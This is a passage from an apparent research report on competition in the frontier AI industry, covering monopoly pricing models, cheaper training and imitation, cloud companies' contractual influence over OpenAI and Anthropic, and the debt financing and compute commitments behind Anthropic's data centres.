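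Korinek and Vipra also ask whether the market could tip toward one company, as many online platforms did. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when others join, so the network effects that helped social networks dominate are weak here. Habit, user data and economies of scale could still protect a leader. They add that a developer with the best model could use it to build the next one faster and pull steadily further ahead. This would happen only if further progress didn't become difficult too quickly and the developer kept its best tools from competitors.

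User habit has so far given ChatGPT little protection from competitors. Between May 2025 and May 2026, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from 76.4% to 52.7%, while Gemini's tripled to 27.3% and Claude's rose from 1.6% to 8.9%, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI产业格局拆解* (2026). But the three chatbots together still had 89% of visits, and the gains went to Google and Anthropic, which were already among the largest users of compute.

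Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine what would happen if one company did win. In their model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to a country's businesses. It charges a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that each business pays to use AI at all. The usage fee raises the cost of what the businesses produce. The access fee means that fewer businesses can cover their costs, so customers have fewer products to choose from. The overall effect on the country's welfare, measured as real income, is:

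welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (K ÷ (K + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without AI)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, φ is the access fee, K is each business's other fixed costs, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If α is 0.3, σ is 4 and φ equals K, the middle term is 0.93. The loss of variety alone then lowers the country's real income by about 7%, and the savings from AI must outweigh that loss before anyone is better off.

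The monopolist's prices are limited because businesses can go back to employing people. When AI displaces workers, their wages fall, which makes going back cheaper and lowers the highest price that businesses will accept for AI. The monopolist typically charges as much as this limit allows, and raises one of its fees if a government caps the other. In this model, displaced workers can face higher prices as well as lower wages, because a small rise in the price of AI after businesses adopt it makes goods more expensive without bringing back the old jobs.

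Much of this harm depends on the model's assumptions that there is only one supplier and that its profits leave the country. Because it assumes a single supplier, the model can't show whether compute costs will lead to a monopoly. It fits a country that imports all its AI much better than it fits the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton suggest that it may also be a reasonable approximation where profits stay in the country but reach few people. They say that open models and companies that quickly copy the leaders might limit a monopolist's prices.

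### Cheaper training and imitation

DeepSeek provided the best-known challenge to the idea that large compute needs keep developers out. In December 2024, the company reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value (Nicolas, 2026, *The moat is moot*).

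Much of the dispute that followed was about what the $5.6 million covered. DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure didn't include salaries either. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu found at the other three developers, V3's research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total.

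These estimates can all be roughly right because they measure different things. A company that already has the chips and knows what works can train another model of V3's size for about $6 million. An entrant also has to pay for the research, but it can rent servers instead of buying $1 billion of them. MiniMax, for example, rents all its research compute from cloud companies. Even $58 million is only about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so DeepSeek's result remains strong evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier for much less than the leaders spend.

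One reason is that followers can skip many failed experiments. They read published research, hear rumours about what worked and study the leaders' models. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this through more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research spending than of the leaders', as they do at MiniMax. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's once Denain and Wu leave out its video models, so their data don't show whether followers need fewer experiments.

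Better algorithms and chips also make a given level of ability cheaper. Nicolas cites an estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold every year. According to Huxiu, the OECD found a much slower decline, with quality-adjusted prices for text models falling by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The estimates probably differ because the tenfold figure tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed standard, while many customers keep buying better models.

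Cheaper training also helps the leading developers, who can use the savings to train larger models. It therefore lowers the cost of matching last year's best model more than the cost of building this year's. An entrant has a large market if a model as good as last year's best is enough for most work, but it has to keep up with the leaders' spending if customers insist on the best model.

The record of recent entrants suggests that catching up with the leading developers takes a lot of money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. But few people can spend that much, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai entered with far less money and are still some way behind the leaders.

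### The two unknowns

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the future of the market depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Combining the two gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build applications and reach users |
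| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure owners, with some room for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | General-purpose models mostly are, specialised ones aren't | Low | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and large technology companies |

Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' current valuations. In the Brent Crude AI scenario, named after the crude oil, models are very expensive to build but customers don't care whose they use, so developers can't avoid the price war that Korinek and Vipra described. High compute needs alone therefore don't guarantee a developer lasting profits.

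Big AI best describes the top of the market in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in seven months, even though customers could choose much cheaper models, so many clearly don't regard models as interchangeable. Slightly below the frontier, the market looks more like Generic AI, with falling prices and developers that spend a small fraction of what OpenAI does. The investor 谢思远 (Xie Siyuan), whom 吕 interviewed, expects this split to persist, with users moving toward mid-range models while profits go to the leading ones.

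Gahntz also argues that the suppliers of chips and compute win in all four scenarios. OpenAI's spending on compute is set to triple in 2026, so the investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 have so far been wrong to expect that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Gahntz's claim is least certain in the Generic AI scenario, where each task would require much less compute, so people would have to use far more AI for suppliers to win.

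## How cloud companies gain influence over AI developers

Companies that sell compute provided much of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to reach the frontier, long before the developers' sales could cover the cost. In return, those companies received shares, a large customer for their data centres and contractual rights over some of the developers' decisions. Since 2025, OpenAI has negotiated the removal of most of the restrictions in its contract with Microsoft. Anthropic has spread its dependence over several suppliers, many of which sell competing AI models.

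### How an investment comes back as cloud revenue

In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer commits to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, call this "circular spending". The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) collects publicly reported figures for three partnerships, two of them with Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, about as much as Amazon was then investing in it. Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

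Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, the developer spends $3 billion of that on the investor's cloud, and the compute costs the investor $1.5 billion to provide. The cloud company has then paid a net $2.5 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion. It also keeps the machines if the developer fails. One company in the FTC study noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself in that case.

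FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. At least one of the companies, however, has said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, negotiated by different teams.

The developers got compute when others were waiting months for it, and some received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones. They also gave their investors some of the rights in this table.

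| Right | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The developer may use only one cloud, or sell through only one | Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was OpenAI's only cloud until January 2025 |
| Right of first refusal | The developer must offer an order to the cloud company before placing it elsewhere | Microsoft had one from January to October 2025 |
| Model licence | The cloud company may use the developer's models and related technology | Microsoft has one until 2032 |
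| Revenue share | One company pays the other a percentage of its sales | OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% |
| Parity | The developer must offer its models on the partner's cloud as soon, and in as good a form, as it does itself | At least one of the three partnerships |
| Consultation | The cloud company hears about important decisions early or can comment on them | At least one of the three partnerships |
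| Veto | The cloud company can block a decision | The FTC staff describe none in their published text |

An exclusivity agreement can give a cloud company something much like a veto over a developer's plans. A developer allowed to use only one cloud can't train a larger model until that supplier has enough machines, even if another company has them ready.

### What Microsoft gave up and what it kept

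Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI gave up the choice of where to train and run its models, and Microsoft decided how much capacity to build and when. OpenAI got a supercomputer built for its sole use, which Microsoft said in 2020 was among the five largest publicly known. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving from its old systems to Azure 17 months after the deal.

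In January 2023, the companies confirmed the exclusivity for research, products and the API. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and was the only cloud company that could sell OpenAI's API, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). A business that wanted to build on OpenAI's models had to buy from OpenAI or Microsoft, even if it used another cloud for everything else.

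In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. Three months later, when OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute became a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now look for sites and suppliers itself, but Microsoft could still take an order for new capacity before a competitor did. Microsoft remained the only cloud company selling OpenAI's API.

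In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could choose its own suppliers, but only after it contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at $135 billion.

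The October agreement also changed who could decide that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the claim. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell the API and its share of OpenAI's revenue were to last until AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end them by declaring AGI on its own.

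OpenAI could also now develop some products with other companies, sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft listed these as changes, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted them. That contract had also restricted Microsoft, which was now free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute limits far above the size of the systems then in use.

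OpenAI and Microsoft announced a further amendment to their agreement on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence, which still runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will launch first on Azure unless Microsoft, in its own words, "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this wording means Microsoft loses the first launch only if both conditions are met.

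The amendment let OpenAI decide where to sell its models, and customers benefited. Amazon's chief executive said the same day that OpenAI's models would reach Amazon's cloud customers within weeks. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that Microsoft was partly giving up a position it was already losing, because OpenAI had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds before the amendment.

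In exchange for ending the exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, even if it reaches AGI, which would previously have ended the payments. If the reported 20% rate applied to all of OpenAI's revenue of more than $40 billion a year, the payments would exceed $8 billion a year.

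Over seven years, Microsoft gave up most of its power over where OpenAI buys compute and sells its models. It kept a large stake, a licence and a share of revenue, and OpenAI remained a customer with $250 billion of orders.

### Anthropic's investors also compete with it

Anthropic never relied on a single cloud to the same extent. It trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, though Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner (Anthropic, 2026). These suppliers also own a large part of the company, which listed on the stock market in November 2026.

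The ownership figures in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) gives Nvidia's and Microsoft's earlier commitments. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) covers the shares suppliers agreed to buy at the listing.

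| Investor | Money invested or committed | Stake after the listing | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | 14.6% | Cloud services and Trainium chips |
| Google | About $33 billion | 13.4% | Cloud services and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10 billion in 2025 and $10 billion at the listing | No figure | Chips |
| Microsoft | $5 billion in 2025 and less than $6 billion at the listing | No figure | Cloud services |

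Amazon's stake could grow to 23.6% if it converted all the notes it still holds into shares. The notes convert only while Amazon owns 12% or less, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. Google's contract capped its stake at 15%, according to court documents that Nolan cites.

Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to outvote Anthropic's founders. The shares generally carry no vote, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The shares gain ordinary votes only when the investor sells them. Any influence Amazon and Google have over Anthropic therefore has to come from their contracts and from Anthropic's need for their services.

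Some of those contracts make money available only if Anthropic meets certain targets. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that, under contracts filed with the prospectus, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity is involved. Such terms reward Anthropic for growing quickly and for using more of Amazon's capacity. The strength of these incentives is unclear because Anthropic redacted the targets. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing also fulfilled part of what it had promised, leaving another $10 billion that Anthropic can request if it meets certain conditions.

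Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has also committed to pay the three cloud companies at least $276 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can threaten to place its next order elsewhere, but it can't easily cancel existing ones.

AI developers can also depend on cloud companies for sales. According to Lichtenberg, 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might prioritize their own compute needs, or those of other developers they have invested in, and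 might use what they learn to compete with it. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that any of this has happened.

Outsiders can check only some of these arrangements. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed in 2026. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships it counted: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX.

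### Renting from the owner of a competitor

SpaceX became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers in May 2026, although SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly attacked Anthropic. SpaceX rented out its Colossus 1 data centre partly because it had trouble using the site for its own models. Bloomberg reported delays in connecting Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other sites and mismatches between chips (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

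SpaceX and Anthropic have already changed the terms of their computing deal at least once. SpaceX's first public filing, quoted in Willison (2026), set the rent at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and let either company leave on 90 days' notice. The rent would total nearly $45 billion if the deal lasted three years, which is the figure in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's final prospectus added that neither company could give notice during the first three months. Those three months plus the 90 days' notice make up the 180-day lease that Musk described on X. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX had requested the short term and added that "we might need it back at some point".

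By October the deal was much larger and harder to leave quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the two companies' filings side by side:

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
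| When either side can first give notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

SpaceX could therefore take back the first block of compute from about April 2027 and the rest a couple of months later. A frontier developer would struggle to replace so much capacity in 90 days, especially if its other suppliers had no spare capacity. The same clause lets Anthropic avoid paying most of the $120.5 billion, but it can't avoid its minimum commitments to the three clouds.

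SpaceX would also lose a lot if the deal ended. It told the US securities regulator in June that it didn't substantially depend on the deal, because it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them itself. But in the third quarter, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would provide about half of SpaceX's revenue if SpaceX's other sales stayed the same. In response to November reports that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would happily take the compute back but that the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

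### What the FTC staff found and didn't find

The FTC study gives the best view so far of the partnerships' private terms, because the agency could compel companies to answer. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Its staff read the internal documents and written answers the companies provided through September 2024, along with public information up to January 2025. They published the results with many passages blacked out and most companies unnamed, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding describes.

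Several findings went beyond what the companies had announced. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively couldn't release a model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or give its own API customers a substantially better model than the one on that cloud. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One document described a partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends from its partner. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams.

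The staff thought these terms might harm competition in three ways. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to compute. Spending commitments, exclusivity and software written for one company's chips might make it hard for a developer to switch cloud companies. And a cloud company might use a partner's confidential information to build competing products.

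The evidence for the first harm comes closest to showing an effect. In a 2023 internal document, one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of compute and couldn't sign long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips and using a disproportionate share of them. The documents show that small developers were losing out in a shortage, but not that a cloud company withheld chips to protect its partner. The staff didn't know whether supply to start-ups had since improved.

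The FTC staff didn't establish that any company had broken the law, that developers had become trapped, or that a cloud company had gained an unfair lead from confidential information. They didn't interview competitors or define a market, and they left the effect on competition to a fuller investigation. They also couldn't tell how the partners' discounts compared with those that other large customers had negotiated privately. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two other commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly agreed with the report and partly dissented in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

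The study's account of contracts is also out of date. Microsoft has since given up the exclusivity that was the study's clearest example of lock-in, while Anthropic's commitments have grown from a few billion dollars to hundreds of billions.

### Do suppliers steer the developers?

If cloud companies steer AI developers, there should be cases in which a cloud company used a right to stop or change a developer's decision. FTC staff describe no such cases in the published text of their report, though the redacted passages may include some. They say only that companies had exercised their consultation rights to varying degrees.

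The closest public example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered him a job. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft's licence and chips made the prospect of it continuing without OpenAI a credible threat to the board, which soon brought Altman back. Most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave, so the licence can't explain the outcome by itself.

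A cloud company's rights can also shape a developer's decisions without anyone invoking them. Until 2025, OpenAI's exclusive contract tied its growth to how fast Microsoft built data centres. Until April 2026, companies couldn't buy OpenAI's API through Amazon's cloud. The contract ruled out such requests in advance, so nobody had to block them individually, and counting open disputes would miss most of this influence.

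The developers' bargaining position has improved since they signed their first contracts. Microsoft gave up its strongest rights over OpenAI within 16 months. Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April 2026. Seven chip and cloud suppliers later agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure fell from about double its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the same months of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

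Anthropic attributes that fall to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. Suppliers may not have lowered their prices, so the fall is weaker evidence of equal bargaining than it looks. It does mean that Anthropic can pay for more of its compute from sales, which makes it less reliant on investors who are also suppliers.

OpenAI and Anthropic now seem able to refuse terms that would give one supplier control over their models. They have much less power over when new capacity arrives, and their large fixed commitments limit how fast they can change suppliers. Lina Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported. A conflict of interest gives a supplier a reason to act against a developer, but the supplier also needs a way to do so without losing one of its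 largest customers. Smaller developers lack that protection. One with a single cloud provider and little revenue would be in much the same position as OpenAI was in 2019, but with far larger competitors ahead of it in the queue for chips.

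## How the projects are financed and what happens if the money runs out

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres, when its annual sales were running at less than $9 billion. Other companies borrowed most of the money. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders have committed nearly $50 billion, about $35 billion of it for chips and $15 billion for buildings. In both cases a large supplier has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. This promise, called a backstop, makes borrowing cheaper and gives the supplier a claim on the compute if the developer fails.

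### Borrowing to buy the chips

AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this kind of deal (a special purpose vehicle), borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It uses the money to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chip systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the TPU racks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment securing it.

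The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different levels of risk. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, backs the two safer ones.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

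The vehicle's owners reportedly put in about $800 million, just over 2% of the total, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Because that money can absorb only small losses, the lenders depend on Anthropic's payments, Broadcom's promise and the resale value of the racks.

The vehicle, not Anthropic, owes the debt. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Cape Fear Advisors had to reconstruct the deal from other companies' filings and announcements. Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report that the backstop was at most $29 billion, but called Anthropic only "a customer". Each company had disclosed what the rules required, but the deal still illustrates a concern that West (2026) raised with the US Senate's banking committee in June: big technology companies used to fund AI infrastructure largely from their revenues, and the industry now relies increasingly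 on complex and opaque financing.

### Borrowing to build the data centres

Five project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centres. Each will own its site and lease the finished building to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google supports Fluidstack's rent. The last column shows each site's debt divided by its IT power.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per GW |
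|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 billion |

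These figures measure borrowing, and a developer that puts in more of its own money borrows less for the same building. The gap between Abernathy and River Bend may therefore be a poor measure of the difference in their construction costs.

The chips require much more financing than the buildings. They add $34.5 billion per gigawatt if the $34.5 billion buys exactly 1 GW of TPU systems, or about $24 billion if the same systems fill all five sites. A fully equipped gigawatt then carries roughly $35 billion to $45 billion of debt, 70% to 75% of it for chips. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's sites, about $38 billion per gigawatt, falls within that range.

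In the announcement published by Apollo (2026), Broadcom and its partners describe the chip deal as the first transaction on a platform meant to support more than 20 GW for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. At this deal's cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would require about $480 billion to $690 billion.

### What a backstop is worth

Investors asked for a rate 2.75 percentage points higher on the B tranche than on A2. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million in the first full year. If the A2 debt were a loan with equal annual payments over five years, the higher rate would add about $2.2 billion in total, or just under 8%. Epoch treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors.

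An 8% saving is useful but wouldn't decide who can compete. How much investors will lend matters more, and the interest rates don't show whether they would have lent the other $30 billion without Broadcom. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but to a developer whose revenue was growing extraordinarily fast. A developer with slower growth and no rich sponsor would pay more, borrow much less or fail to borrow at all. Some suppliers need a sponsor too. Forkast reports that Anthropic's arrangement with Volta, a seven-month-old start-up, relies on a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, which moves the risk from the start-up to established banks.

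Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Anthropic deals support this conclusion, but only for developers that a large supplier wants to back. Suppliers choose whom to back for their own reasons. Broadcom's platform finances chips that Broadcom sells, and the Ohio campus backed by Nvidia's guarantee will host only Nvidia systems. A developer that wants cheap debt on this scale may therefore have to accept the supplier's hardware. A developer that no supplier wants to back has to find investors willing to take the whole risk.

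### Paying for compute whether or not it is used

Lenders and cloud companies will spend billions on a site only if someone has promised to pay for it. The usual promise is a take-or-pay commitment, under which the customer owes a minimum amount even if it leaves the machines idle. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing and its later amendments gave outsiders their first detailed view of how much one frontier developer has promised to pay.

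The amendment of 2 November put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. Of this, $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, including about $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

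Press reports also gave lower totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported a range of $542 billion to $567 billion from the original October filing. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip leases and reported as much as $750 billion. Some of those leases belong to Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres while Anthropic leases the compute. Its lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects the programme to provide a growing share of its compute and make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it.

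About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, comes from contracts that can still be cancelled or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. For example, the supplier may have to find financing, secure a site or get a regulator's approval. Anthropic may owe the money once the conditions are met, so these payments aren't simply optional. Only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year comes from such contracts. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under agreements with no fixed price.

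Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big clouds are much firmer. Sean gives the terms from the November amendment, which has higher amounts for Google and Microsoft than the draft prospectus.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
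| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

If Anthropic used only $90 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe Google the remaining $31.3 billion. Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only after they deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays both its compute and its bill.

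Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Herrera and Kahn report that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. That is less than a sixth of what it owes in the year from October. Anthropic has been offering discounts to large customers that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of the risk on to them.

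Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more by listing on the stock market, and its third-quarter sales of $17 billion equal about $68 billion a year. The following years are harder because the remaining commitments to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Revenue has to rise by about 70% from that rate to cover them, before salaries and other costs. It grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so the target is modest if demand holds up, but Anthropic would have a very serious problem if growth stopped.

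A developer can also lose money by committing to too little compute. Anthropic had to buy about $5 billion of extra short-term compute in the third quarter, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a developer with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Anthropic has since signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new contracts, and outsiders can't check how much growth its current low-growth case assumes.

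### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Circular investment, which the FTC staff called "circular spending", can also take the form of loans and guarantees. This is an old practice in industries with expensive equipment, where the manufacturer often knows more than a bank does about what the equipment is worth. In AI the sums have become very large. Forlini reports that Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion in potential financing, on top of its backstop. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit line from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute.

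Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, which takes little cash from Nvidia at the start. The guarantee helps SB Energy, the landlord, borrow money and build the campus, which is then filled with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is paid for the chips when it delivers them, but it has to pay on the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults, which could happen years later.

If demand for AI fell sharply, OpenAI would be more likely to miss its rent, and Nvidia would have to pay on the guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. Broadcom has the same exposure to Anthropic. It told investors in April that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

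Circular investment hides how much demand depends on the suppliers' own willingness to take risks. If Nvidia and Broadcom became more cautious, some of the orders they plan around would disappear. This is a stronger criticism than the one critics sometimes make, that the same dollars are going round in a circle, which would be fair if the developers had few other customers. Anthropic now brings in about $17 billion a quarter, and much of it comes from businesses that are not part of these deals, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both customers and investors.

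### If Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic stopped paying for both the racks and the space at the five sites, AI XPV Platform would have no money coming in to pay its lenders. Broadcom could take over the lease, which would give it the use of the racks and keep the payments going, or it could arrange a sale. The proceeds of a sale would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom would cover what they were still owed, up to its limit. Anything left over would go to the B lenders.

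The table shows three possible sales, assuming for simplicity that all $34.5 billion is still outstanding and that Broadcom's limit is $29 billion.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| $14 billion | $16 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
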